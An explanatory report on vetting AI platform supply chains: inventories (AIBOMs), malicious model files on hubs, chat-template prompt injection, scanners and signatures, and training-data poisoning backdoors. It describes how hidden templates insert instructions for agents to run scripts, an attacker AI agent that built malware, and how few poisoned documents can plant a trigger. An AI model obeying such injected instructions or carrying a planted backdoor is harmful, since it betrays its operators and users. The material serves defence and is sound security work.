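# Security vetting and supply-chain trust in rapidly deployed AI platforms

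## The parts of an AI platform and how to list them

An AI platform is software that people use to do work with one or more AI models, such as answering customers, writing code or searching company records. Nearly all organisations get some parts of their platform from others. They download models, install software packages written by volunteers or vendors, connect plugins, and rent computers and finished AI services. A platform's AI supply chain is all the models, data, software, add-ons and services from outside parties that it depends on. Vetting means checking a component or its supplier before relying on it, and again when it changes. A team that launches a platform within weeks has to decide quickly which of these parts to trust.

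An example is a retailer's customer-support agent, a program that reads a customer's message, looks up the order and can issue a small refund. The agent uses a language model. The retailer downloaded the model's weights (the file of numbers that training produces) from a model hub, a site where anyone can publish models. An inference server, which needs a few dozen software packages to run, loads the weights and computes the replies. The agent also has two add-ons. An MCP server, a program that offers tools to agents through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol, finds orders and pays refunds. A skill, a package of written instructions, gives the agent the returns procedure. The retailer trained the model further on old support conversations (training data), and the agent searches the help-centre articles before each reply (retrieval data). For languages the main model handles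 badly, the agent calls a second model hosted by another company. Everything else runs on a cloud company's servers.

Each of these parts gets some of the platform's access, whether or not its job requires it. A package that only formats dates runs inside the inference server, so it can usually read whatever the server can read, including customers' messages and the key to the order database. Some model files can carry code that runs when the server loads them. The text of help articles goes into the model's input. NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, joint guidance from several countries' cyber agencies, warns that a model can mistake data for an instruction, so text in a help article could lead this model to pay a refund.

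Attackers used inherited access of this kind in August 2025. Many firms had connected Drift, Salesloft's AI chat agent for sales, to their customer records at Salesforce. The connection relied on OAuth tokens, digital keys that let one program act inside another without a password. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, attackers used compromised Drift tokens to export large volumes of data from Salesforce customers between 8 and 18 August, and perhaps for longer. A Google analyst told CyberScoop that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. RH-ISAC's *Salesloft Drift AI Abused for Further Attacks on Salesforce Environments* records that two confirmed victims, the security companies Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks, lost business contact information and details of support cases.

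### What can go wrong, and what to ask

A vulnerability is a flaw, usually unintended, that an attacker can use. The usual response is to install the maker's fix. A malicious component is one that somebody built or altered to harm the person who installs it. Updating it from the same source doesn't solve the problem, so the retailer has to remove it and replace every key it could have read. Accidental exposure means that a mistake has left data or a key where outsiders can reach it, such as in a storage folder open to the whole internet. The code may have no flaw, and there may be no attacker yet. News reports tend to call all three problems "insecure", but readers can infer little about the number of malicious components from a count of vulnerabilities.

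A reviewer has four questions to ask about any part:

- Who made it?
- Is it unchanged since its maker published it?
- What does it do?
- What may it touch?

Evidence of where a component came from is called provenance, and integrity means that the component has not been altered. A good answer to one question does not answer the others. Reviewers commonly check integrity with a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file and that changes if the file does. But as NCSC New Zealand points out, a matching hash verifies data only against its source, so it does not detect tampering before publication. Drift was a genuine product from a known company, and its failure was damaging because of what it could access. The retailer also has the most control over access. It may be unable to rewrite the refund tool, but it can issue the tool a key that opens one order at a time and limits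 refunds to €50.

Trust also accumulates. Suppose the support agent has 40 parts and each has a 0.5% chance of compromise in a year, independently of the rest. (The 0.5% is an illustration; nobody measured it.) One part stays sound with probability 0.995, and all 40 do so with probability 0.995^40, about 0.82. The chance that at least one fails is therefore

1 − 0.995^40 ≈ 0.18, or about 18%.

With 20 parts the result is about 9.5%, and it is almost the same with 40 parts that each carry half the risk. In this simple model, halving the number of parts by removing those the platform does not need therefore reduces the result about as much as making every part twice as safe.

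The parts are usually not independent, because several packages may have the same maintainer, download from the same registry or run on the same cloud. If each part's risk stays at 0.5%, these ties may lower the 18% chance of any failure, and they cannot raise it above 20%, the sum of the 40 risks. In the extreme case, where all 40 parts fail together or not at all, the chance of any failure is only 0.5%, but a failure then takes down everything the retailer runs, and every other company with the same suppliers is hit too. The Drift theft also affected many companies through a shared supplier. Ties can raise the individual risks as well, since an attacker who takes over one package may find in it the password for publishing another. The 18% figure illustrates how small risks add up and is not a forecast.

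### The inventory

An organization can ask these questions only about parts it knows it has, so the first task is to list them. For ordinary software, this list is called a software bill of materials (SBOM). An SBOM for AI, often called an AIBOM, is a machine-readable list that covers models and datasets as well as software. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, made up of the G7 countries' cyber agencies, worked with the European Commission on *SBOM for AI: Minimum Elements*, published in May 2026. The document groups the information in an SBOM for AI into seven clusters.

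| Cluster | Elements | What it describes | Example for the support agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The inventory itself: author, date, tool, signature | The retailer's security team wrote version 1.2 |
| System level properties | 9 | The whole system: components, producer, data flows, intended use | Some messages go to an outside company for translation |
| Models | 13 | Each model's identity, producer, hash, licence, lineage, training | The main model derives from an earlier public one |
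| Datasets properties | 10 | Each dataset's identity, provenance, sensitivity, licence | Old conversations contain names and addresses |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Supporting software, and a link to any hardware list | Libraries and runtime for the inference server |
| Security properties | 4 | Controls, certifications, security contacts, known vulnerabilities | A filter screens incoming messages |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security test results and operating figures | Uptime, and scores for resistance to manipulation |

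These AI elements add to an older, general list for all software. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and its partners in many countries issued the current version, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), on 29 July. It has 17 data fields. Nine describe the SBOM document, and eight describe each component: name, version, producer, identifiers, licence, hash value, hash algorithm and dependency relationship. Much of the G7 list applies the same fields to models. It also adds information with no counterpart in ordinary software, such as how a model was trained, which model it came from, where a dataset originated and where customers' data flows.

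CISA and its partners also set out six practices, two of which matter a great deal for vetting. First, an SBOM should cover all components, including transitive dependencies, which are the packages that other packages need. A buyer who reads about a new vulnerability can then conclude that the product is not affected if the vulnerable package is not in the list. Second, an SBOM author who leaves a field empty should state whether the information is unknown or withheld, so that the buyer knows whether to do more research or talk to the supplier.

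Two data formats, SPDX from the Linux Foundation and CycloneDX from the security foundation OWASP, specify how to record the listed elements so that other programs can read them. Both had fields for AI by April 2024, according to VentureBeat's *Seven steps to AI supply chain visibility*. A buyer has little reason to insist on one of them, and CISA advises organisations to accept any widely used format that works with the others.

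The G7 working group states that the elements on its list are not mandatory, but Friedman and Leiserson (2026), in *Driving AI Transparency*, argue that an optional list can hardly serve as a minimum. They also find some entries, such as "security controls", too open-ended for different organisations to fill in consistently. (They count 48 fields, but the published lists add up to 50.) Their own starting set for a model is shorter, with name, version, identifiers, hash or equivalent, licence, supplier, origin, lineage and supporting documents. Supplier and origin are separate because the site that supplies a model is often not run by the organisation that trained it. This smaller set is probably a better starting point for a team in a hurry, since a complete short list is more useful in an emergency than an incomplete long one.

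The inventory below is an invented example for the support agent. Its 32 packages and eight other parts make up the 40 counted in the calculation above.

| Part | Name and version | Maker, and supplier if different | Integrity check | What it may touch | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | Open-weight chat model 2.1, with the retailer's further training | An AI lab, through a model hub | Hashes of the original and retrained weights | Every message and reply | The lab withholds its training data |
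| Inference server | Release 0.9.4 | An open-source project | Hash and signature | Messages, database key | None |
| 32 software packages | Separate SBOM, with a link | Various, through a registry | One hash for each package | Whatever the server can read | Producer unknown for three |
| Order and refund tool (MCP server) | Release 1.3 | A software vendor | Hash | Orders; refunds up to €50 | Vendor withholds its own package list |
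| Returns skill | Copy of 4 November 2026 | A consultant | Hash | The agent's instructions | None |
| Training data | Support conversations, 2023–2025 | The retailer | Hash of the archive | The model's behaviour | None |
| Retrieval data | Help articles, copy of 1 December 2026 | The retailer and product makers | Hash of the copy | The model's input | Authors of older articles unknown |
| Translation model | The provider's current version | An AI company | None available | Messages in some languages | Provider withholds weights, data and change dates |
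| Hosting | Rented servers in one region | A cloud company | Provider's certificates | Disks and memory | Subcontractors unknown |

The hash column lets the retailer notice a changed file, and the last column lists what to ask suppliers. If a flaw is reported in release 0.9.4 of the inference server, the security team can use the inventory to find the affected system in minutes. However, the inventory alone won't alert the team to the flaw. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group considers an SBOM for AI insufficient on its own and wants organisations to link it to vulnerability scanners and to security advisories, the public notices that describe a vulnerability and usually its fix.

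### What an inventory leaves out

The translation model is the weakest entry in the table because the retailer can record its provider and product name but has no file to hash. If the provider changes the weights and keeps the name, the inventory won't show it. CISA and its partners see a similar difficulty with all online services. Providers change them so often that issuing a new SBOM each time could overwhelm both providers and customers, although a provider could offer snapshots that customers' programs fetch automatically. *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), from the law firm Morgan Lewis, suggests that for higher-risk uses, buyers may want contracts that oblige the vendor to update the inventory promptly when models, datasets or components change. This is worth asking for with a hosted model, because nothing on the retailer's own machines will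 reveal the change.

Tools that an agent loads while it runs are harder still to list, because the agent may connect to a new MCP server in the middle of a task, hours after somebody last updated the inventory. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes malicious servers that an agent cannot tell from legitimate ones and that leak data through instructions hidden in their tool descriptions. Friedman and Leiserson, who advocate AIBOMs, accept that an inventory can show what a system consists of but cannot fully capture its state or behaviour at a given moment.

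*AgentRiskBOM* (2026), a proposal for a bill of materials for agents, observes that an ordinary SBOM describes the composition of software and has no place for an agent's authority to act. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group considered an element for a system's autonomy and recognised that it mattered for security, but left it out, noting that countries may deal with it differently, for instance through safety requirements. The sample adds the column "What it may touch" because a reviewer could complete most of the official elements without learning that the refund tool can pay out money.

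Many entries are unverified claims by the supplier. The author's digital signature on an SBOM shows who signed it and that nobody has altered it since, but not that its contents are true. CISA and its partners treat accuracy and completeness as separate from their minimum elements, and mention tools that analyse finished programs as one way to find components the list omits. For training data, there is often no list to check. Friedman and Leiserson say the largest commercial developers frequently treat the data and lineage of their models as trade secrets, and they want inventories to state openly when this information is missing.

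The best measurement of how much suppliers do disclose comes from Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*. They took a snapshot of 2.9 million public models on the hub Hugging Face, kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads, and ran an OWASP tool that builds an AIBOM from whatever the publisher has posted. The tool also scores each result for completeness out of 100. The average was 54.31, and no model scored above 68.7. Even this flatters the inventories, since 20 of the 100 points are for structural fields that every file had. The fields that a reviewer needs most were much emptier:

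| Information in the generated AIBOM | Share of models |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73.14% |
| Datasets | 39.35% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Safety-risk assessment | 9.76% |
| Description of any kind | 99.99% |
| Description with meaningful content | 0.22% |

The last two rows show that nearly every model had a description, but all but 211 of those descriptions were placeholders. A filled field is therefore no evidence of quality, and a buyer who checks only that an AIBOM exists or passes a format test learns very little. The tool may have caused some of the gaps. Several fields, including intended use, were blank for all 97,940 models, and Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that its extraction method may affect which fields appear. The tool is less likely to explain the differences between models. Where the publisher linked a research paper and named its datasets, 49% of the AIBOMs included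 technical limitations, compared with 7% where the publisher did neither.

One remedy is to produce the record during training instead of piecing it together afterwards. Erfan and colleagues describe a tool, AIBoMGen, that does this by creating a signed inventory containing hashes of the data and details of the computing environment. This reduces the need to take the supplier's word. But developers have to choose to use AIBoMGen, and it can't create such a record for models that have already been trained.

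### How many organisations keep inventories

Surveys cover ordinary SBOMs far better than AI SBOMs. *SBOM Adoption State of Play* (2026), from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, surveyed 334 organisations at the end of 2025. It found that 78% had started with SBOMs, but 44% were still at the pilot or limited stage, and only 9% had a mature, automated practice. Of all respondents, 44% used CycloneDX, 29% used SPDX, 17% used a proprietary format and 11% used no standard format. These figures probably overstate general adoption, because about two thirds of the respondents were large enterprises and more than 80% were companies directly affected by the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which makes SBOMs compulsory for digital products.

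Companies that buy software are worse served by SBOMs than companies that produce it. Among ENISA's respondents, 39% said they never received SBOMs for the commercial software they bought, another 39% said they rarely did, and 2% said they always did. Only 10% required SBOMs in their supplier contracts. An earlier study, *Establishing a Baseline of Software Supply Chain Security Task Adoption* (2025), also found that producing and using SBOMs were among the least common supply-chain security practices. Its interviews suggest that some companies see SBOMs as a compliance formality.

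There is only indirect evidence of how widely AI inventories are used. VentureBeat reports that adoption is significantly lower than for ordinary SBOMs but gives no figure. *AIBoMGen* (2026), the paper on the tool of that name, attributes low use to limited awareness, immature tools and the work of keeping lists current. Friedman and Leiserson, who are close to the field, know of more than one major contractor that claims to keep AIBOMs internally, but this evidence is anecdotal.

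The law will help buyers less than its wording may suggest. The Cyber Resilience Act becomes fully applicable in December 2027. According to ENISA's summary, it requires manufacturers to list at least the top-level dependencies and show the list to market authorities on request, but not to publish it. In the United States, Morgan Lewis finds a binding SBOM requirement for certain medical devices. The G7 list for AI is voluntary everywhere. The retailer should ask each vendor for an SBOM and include the request in its next contract. It should also expect to compile most of the first inventory itself, using its own servers and whatever the suppliers have published.

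## Checking a downloaded model for hidden code

The retailer downloaded its support agent's main model from a hub. Several common model file formats can store code alongside the weights, and this code runs when a computer opens the file or when the model answers a message. Attackers have used it to install malware and steal keys. A reviewer can inspect the files for hidden code, but inspection does not reveal behaviour that the model learned from poisoned data, because that behaviour is in the weights.

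### How a model can run code

The best-known risk comes from pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026), in *ShadowPickle*, call it the most popular format for shared models. A pickle file holds instructions that Python follows to rebuild the saved object. One instruction fetches a named function from a Python library, and another calls that function with values from the file. An ordinary model file uses both to rebuild its tables of weights. A malicious file uses them to fetch and call a function that runs system commands, so the attacker's command runs while the model is still loading. PyTorch, a widely used AI library, has a restricted loader that accepts only functions on an approved list. It has been the default since version 2.6, but a user can turn it off.

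Safetensors files contain no such instructions. They hold a short description of each tensor (a block of numbers), followed by the numbers. The loader also refuses any file whose declared tensors do not fill it exactly, as Düzgün (2026) explains in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, a report for the security project Malspark. The exact fit leaves no spare room for a hidden program. This protects only the weights, and other files in the same repository (the hub's folder for one model) may still hold code.

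People who run models on their own machines often use GGUF, the file format for programs such as llama.cpp, LM Studio and Ollama. A GGUF file contains a header, a metadata table, a list of tensors, padding and the weights, in that order. The program reads only the positions that the header gives, so anyone can add bytes after the last tensor without changing how the model loads or answers. None of these programs runs the added bytes, but the bytes can hold a complete malware program that something else later extracts.

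Most GGUF files also carry a chat template, a small program that runs before every reply and turns the conversation into the exact text the model receives. Models in other formats have the same kind of template in a separate file, so choosing safetensors does not remove this risk. Finally, a repository may ship its own Python code because the model needs functions that the standard libraries lack. The library runs that code if the user has switched on the trust_remote_code option.

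| Format | What happens on loading | Where an attacker can put code or instructions | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle | Python follows the file's instructions | In those instructions | Avoid it, or keep the restricted loader on |
| Safetensors | The loader reads numbers and checks the length | In other files beside the weights | Read the template and any scripts |
| GGUF | The program reads the metadata and weights | In the chat template, or in unread bytes | Supply a reviewed template and check for extra bytes |
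| Repository with its own Python code | The library runs the code if the user allows it | In any of the Python files | Refuse custom code, or read it first |

### Chat-template attacks

llama.cpp and similar programs run the template in a restricted engine that cannot reach the operating system. The attacks that Düzgün found on the hub Hugging Face in November 2026 did not need to. Their templates added sentences to the conversation that never appeared in the chat window, and the model read those sentences as instructions. In the retailer's case, a template could add an order to pay a refund whenever a message contained a certain phrase. The €50 limit on the refund tool's key would cap the loss on each order, whatever the model did.

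Düzgün traced the malicious files to two accounts. The first, Mir2k, hid a Windows trojan after the last tensor in two models. Each model's template made it open every reply with a command that extracted and started the trojan if the user ran it. According to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), a German report on the case, the trojan could read saved browser passwords and record keystrokes, the screen and the webcam. The second account, timdedid, targeted agents. When a message contained a common question phrase, its template inserted a false system instruction to download and run a script. This worked only if the model complied and the agent had permission to run commands. Düzgün could not recover the script, so nobody has established what it did.

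Researchers demonstrated the method before anyone reported such attacks. In July 2025, Pillar Security showed that instructions could be hidden in GGUF templates. According to Düzgün's summary, Fogel et al. (2026) tested the attack on 18 models and four inference engines. The tests included instructions that stayed dormant until a trigger phrase appeared and instructions that took over an agent's tool calls. Both studies used test models, so they show that the attack works on many systems but not how often anyone uses it.

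### Code that comes with the model

Custom Python code can run before the library has read any weights, so a safe weight format does not protect against it. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises a case that JFrog, a software security company, documented on 24 November 2026. An AI agent called ARTEX, built for attacking computer systems, published what looked like an adapted version of a Llama model. The repository's configuration file pointed to Python code that collected passwords and keys from the machine that loaded the model. Two pickle files contained the same code.

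Fourteen seconds after the upload, the code ran on the agent's own machine and posted the agent's API key and database password to the hub. Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published a second model to replace the exposed one. The replacement was harder for scanners to detect. It contained no weights and no pickle file to scan, and Hugging Face showed no warning. The attack failed. The hub disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a victim. Nobody has identified the person who directed the agent.

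Users can refuse custom code, but the refusal works only if the library enforces it. Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, reports three high-severity vulnerabilities in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generating models, which has about seven million downloads a month. The library checked for custom code and loaded it in separate steps. In one case, the two steps looked for different files. In another, an attacker could change the configuration in the roughly 0.3 seconds between two requests. In a variant of the third flaw, the library skipped the check when a user loaded a model from a local copy, so downloading the model first did not protect the user.

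The security company Zafran reported the first two flaws on 19 March 2026, and Hugging Face released the fix, version 0.38.0, 43 days later, on 1 May. Zafran also disclosed a similar flaw in transformers, the hub's library for language models, and said that Hugging Face's security team had acknowledged it. Reviewers should therefore update the loading library before opening an unfamiliar model, but should not rely on it as the only safeguard.

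### How often malicious models turn up

Düzgün's report also contains an unusually broad count. On 26 November 2026 he scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. Of these, 226,310 held GGUF files, according to Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*. After a manual review that set aside research samples and security tests, five malicious repositories remained. They had 2,428 downloads by the next day. The rate depends on which repositories one counts:

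- 5 ÷ 3,273,389 ≈ 1.5 per million, or one in about 655,000 public repositories.
- 5 ÷ 226,310 ≈ 22 per million, or one in about 45,000 repositories with GGUF files.

The second figure is more meaningful because the scan was designed to find malicious GGUF files. Local Model Watch's *Hugging FaceのGGUFモデルにマルウェア、テンプレート改ざんの手口* (2026), a Japanese account of the method, describes how the scan read the headers and ends of GGUF files and analysed 572,184 chat templates without running them. As described, the scan did not look for commands in pickle files, malicious Python code in repositories, malware hidden in the weights (which researchers showed was possible in 2021), or behaviour that a model had learned in training. Counting all 3.27 million repositories therefore makes the hub look safer than the evidence supports.

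The scan also covered only one day. Hugging Face had removed the 13 repositories in the JFrog case two days earlier, so the scan could not have counted them even if it had looked for Python code. Both rates include only what one person found with one method, so the true number of malicious models is probably higher.

Local Model Watch marks the findings as unconfirmed because they rest on a single report. KIberblick found some support for them. On 29 November, it found that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories. It also found a copy of one timdedid model on Ollama's own hub, with a hash matching the one Düzgün had published.

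The two Mir2k models had 1,488 and 458 downloads, about 80% of the total, and the three timdedid repositories, which held identical copies of one model, shared the other 482. The total rose from 1,502 on the day of the scan to 2,428 a day later, and Faisal gives 2,807 for 28 November. Nobody knows how many computers were infected. The title of Düzgün's report counts the downloads as victims, but one person can download a file several times, and many who had the file may never have run the command.

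The Next Web (2026) reports that the security company Protect AI examined more than four million models and identified about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 of them. That is up to 1.3% of models, thousands of times the rate in Düzgün's scan. However, Protect AI's scanners flag any file that could do harm, which can include files that use an unusual function for a legitimate purpose, while Düzgün counted only files he had judged malicious after inspecting them.

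### Choosing a publisher and a format

Vetting starts with choosing which account to download from. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (May 2026) described a repository that posed as OpenAI's genuine Privacy Filter release. Its publisher had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and added a script that installed password-stealing software on Windows. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the fake reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes within 18 hours. The attackers probably inflated these numbers. Popularity is therefore poor evidence of safety, especially for a model only a few days old.

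KIberblick recommends following the link from the maker's website instead of searching the hub by name, and using the maker's own GGUF version if there is one. If somebody else converted the model, the reviewer should check who runs the account, how long it has been active and how they produced the file. The Mir2k account would have failed on age alone, since it dated from 22 November. Its owner had also already created 12 empty repositories, some with the names of expected models such as Qwen4-27B. All five malicious repositories offered "uncensored" models, which usually come from someone other than the original maker. A retailer that takes the official release from a known lab avoids these models.

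If the publisher offers both safetensors and pickle files, the reviewer should choose safetensors. If only a pickle file exists, the reviewer should keep the restricted loader on. Converting the file to safetensors removes the pickle instructions from later copies, but the converter normally has to load the pickle first, so the reviewer should run it on an isolated machine.

### Hashes and signatures

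After the download, the reviewer computes the file's hash and compares it with a published one. A hash from the maker's own website is better evidence than one from the hub, because an intruder able to write to the hub could replace a file and its listed hash together. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an intruder reached internal datasets and service credentials in July 2026, though the company found no evidence of tampering with public models.

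A digital signature gives stronger assurance. The publisher hashes each of the model's files and signs the list of hashes with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed that list and that the files still match it. An intruder at the hub could replace the files but could not produce the publisher's signature without the private key. The intruder could still delete the signature, so the check helps only if the retailer refuses unsigned files that should be signed.

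A signature does not show that a model is harmless. Mir2k could have put a valid signature on its trojan. Signatures also give no protection if an attacker stole the maker's key or altered the files before the maker signed them. The reviewer needs to know whose key to expect, and should learn this from somewhere other than the download page.

Tools for signing models are fairly new. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of its model-signing tool in April 2025, and the chip company NVIDIA signs the models it publishes in its own catalogue. There seems to be no public count of signed models on Hugging Face. ThreatRoundup's recommended immediate steps after the JFrog case include pinning a version and keeping the restricted loader on, but not checking a signature, which suggests signatures are not yet a routine defence. For most downloads, the retailer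 will probably have a hash but no signature.

### What scanners catch

A scanner inspects a file for signs of malicious code. Hubs run several scanners on uploaded models, and anyone can run others after downloading. Pradhan and colleagues tested five openly available scanners on models stored as pickle files. They ran each scanner on 3,000 harmless models from Hugging Face and 3,000 malicious ones they had built, with 1,000 in each of three variants.

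| Tool | How it decides | Malicious models caught, of 3,000 | Harmless models flagged, of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | List of known dangerous functions | 0 | 0 |
| ModelScan | List of known dangerous functions | 0 | 0 |
| Fickling | Comparison with an approved list, and code analysis | 3,000 | 2,834 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | Approved list, enforced on loading | 2,039 | 54 |
| ModelTracer | Loads the model and watches what it does | 2,681 | 0 |

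PickleScan and ModelScan missed all the attacks because they used functions missing from the scanners' lists. According to ReversingLabs, researchers at the security company Checkmarx had earlier found other functions that can run code and were not on PickleScan's list. ReversingLabs itself discovered malicious models with damaged pickle files, which PickleScan could not properly scan. Fickling caught every malicious model but also flagged 94% of the harmless ones, so a reviewer would learn almost nothing from its warnings. ModelTracer did best, but it has to run the model.

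The test is harsher than ordinary use. The hardest variant to catch required the victim to first install an altered software package, which replaced a function that scanners trust. The restricted loader caught only 39 of these 1,000 models. The other two variants required the victim to turn the restricted loader off, and it caught all 2,000 of those models when it was on. Someone who leaves the loader on, as it is by default, and installs nothing that the model's page requests is therefore safe from all three. Each variant's 1,000 models also shared just 20 different payloads (pieces of harmful code), so there were fewer independent tests than the totals suggest.

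Those conditions are realistic. Pradhan and colleagues found 31 lists of packages to install among the 3,000 most-liked text-generation repositories. Some legitimate publishers tell users to switch off the restricted loader. In earlier research, the loader rejected 219 of 1,496 models from Hugging Face (about 15%), and a rejection gives a developer with a deadline an obvious reason to switch it off.

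The researchers also uploaded examples to four hubs. None of Hugging Face's five scanners flagged the variant with the altered package, and only the hub's version of PickleScan flagged the other two. OpenCSG's scanner did not scan the files, and ModelScope and GitHub had no scanners designed for models. A page can therefore show no warnings because its files were never scanned. According to KIberblick, Hugging Face's virus scan covers only files under 2 GB, and many chat models are larger. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that antivirus and pickle scanners raised no alert on the Mir2k files.

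Alarms also need interpretation, because malicious models are so rare. Suppose that malicious pickle files were as common as the malicious GGUF repositories in Düzgün's scan, at 22 per million. (The true rate for pickle files may be quite different.) Among a million models, a tool that performed like the restricted loader would stop about 15 of the 22 malicious ones and about 18,000 harmless ones. ModelTracer raised no false alarms in 3,000 trials, but that result is consistent with a true rate of up to 0.1%, or 1,000 false alarms per million models, by the usual 95% bound of three divided by the number of trials. An alarm is therefore a reason to inspect the file, and the absence of an alarm does not show that the file is safe.

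Even when a hub's scanner correctly flags a model as unsafe, the user may not see the warning. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes a model from May 2026 whose pickle files collected sensitive data and contacted outside servers. The hub had flagged it as unsafe but left it available for download. A script that fetches a model by name may never display such a flag.

GGUF files need a different scanner. Düzgün has published one, gguf-radar, which checks for suspicious templates and hidden bytes without running anything. It can also rebuild a clean file with the same weights. KIberblick had not tested the tool, which was two days old at the time, and advised reading the tool's code and running it in isolation.

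### Loading in isolation

A downloaded model should first be loaded on a separate machine, or in a container (a sealed-off environment on a shared machine), with no real keys and no route to internal systems. In the JFrog case, the malicious code looked for keys in the settings of the container where it ran, so the container would not have protected a live database key stored there. The code then sent what it found to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face, which most model servers are allowed to reach. ThreatRoundup therefore advises letting model servers download from Hugging Face but not write to it.

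A model that does nothing suspicious when first loaded may still contain hidden code, so a clean first load is only weak evidence of safety. The templates in the November attacks did nothing until the model received a message, and one was triggered only by a particular phrase. Faisal reports that the Mir2k trojan checked for virtual machines and analysis tools before it continued. The retailer should test the model on a range of customers' questions while it is connected to dummy versions of the order and refund tools, but no test can include every possible trigger.

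Reading a template is more reliable than testing it. A template is usually short enough for a developer to compare with the one in the original maker's release, and any added sentences stand out. Local Model Watch points out that llama.cpp and Ollama also let the user replace the file's template with a reviewed one. The support agent does not need to run system commands, and without that ability it could not have carried out the timdedid instruction.

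### Pinning the version and checking again

The Mir2k files changed after publication. The account uploaded its two models on 22 and 24 November. Both already contained the trojan, but their chat templates were normal. On 26 November it replaced both templates twice, about nine hours apart. A reviewer who read the templates on 25 November would have found nothing wrong. If the retailer's server fetched the latest version each time it started, the harmful template would have arrived the next day without anyone deciding to install it.

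Pinning prevents this. The team records the hash and the hub's revision identifier for the version it checked, and the server loads only that version. KIberblick suggests keeping the approved file in an internal registry and having all of the company's systems copy it from there. The template is part of the GGUF file, so any change to it changes the file's hash, and a pinned server would have rejected the new files.

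Pinning a model version also keeps anything malicious that the first check missed. A team that pinned a Mir2k model on 25 November would have kept the trojan on its disks, but not the template that made the model print the command to start it. A scan for extra bytes would have found the trojan on any of those days, while reading the template would have revealed a problem only from 26 November. The retailer therefore needs to run both checks on every new version before pinning it.

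It should also keep the hashes of models that it no longer uses. Removing a model from a hub does not delete the copies that people have already downloaded or uploaded elsewhere, and files are easy to rename. When researchers publish the hashes of malicious files, as Düzgün did, the security team can search its servers and backups for those files and check its records to see whether the company ever ran one.

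## Checking training data and testing for planted behaviour

A model file can pass every check for hidden code and still hold a harmful model, because the model may have learned harmful behaviour from examples that somebody planted in its training data. Microsoft (2026) treats hidden code and planted training data as separate threats. Malware scanners look for code, but a model trained on planted examples has learned a conditional rule that exists only as numbers among its billions of weights.

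Data poisoning means planting material in training or retrieval data to change what a model does. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as a nonsense word, an ordinary phrase or a date. If the retailer's support agent ran on a backdoored model, it could answer thousands of customers correctly and then approve a refund for anyone who wrote "blue heron".

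### From a web page to a triggered reply

Large language models learn mostly from web pages, which crawlers (programs that download pages automatically) collect in bulk. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) traced how text that an outsider posts in a comment section could reach a training set. They replaced real comments with planted ones in stored pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive, rather than posting on live sites. They then ran the altered pages through the steps that produced Dolma 3, an open training dataset.

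| Step | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment is still there after a program extracts the page's text | 71.9% |
| The page passes simple rules on length, repetition and symbols | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |

Multiplying the five shares gives the chance that a planted comment reaches the dataset from a page picked at random:

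0.034 × 0.719 × 0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471 ≈ 0.00134, or about 0.13%.

An attacker who wanted 250 planted pages in the dataset would have to try about 187,000 pages (250 ÷ 0.00134), of which about 6,300 would have a comment section. Automated commenting tools can handle that volume. The true number may be higher because some sites block automated posting in ways that a stored page does not show. Commercial AI companies may also crawl and filter pages differently.

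Suppose a planted comment remains in the training data and contains a trigger followed by a harmful reply. During training, the model predicts the next piece of text, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the actual text more likely. Because the trigger appears almost nowhere else, these adjustments mostly affect what the model writes after it. When somebody types the trigger months later, the model continues with a harmful reply like the planted one, but it still replies normally to everyone else.

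### How many documents an attacker needs

The target of 250 pages comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For the largest model in this study, 0.1% would be 260 million tokens (words or pieces of words), which few attackers could plant.

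The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, so the largest model's training data contained more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest's. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

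Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and 400 to 900 random tokens. This was meant to train the model to write gibberish after the trigger. The team measured success by the rise in perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is. A rise of 50 already meant visibly degraded text, and 250 poisoned documents produced a rise of more than 200 at every model size. The attack did not work with 100 documents.

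The 250 poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, or 420,000 in total. That was 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Additional clean text did not weaken the attack.

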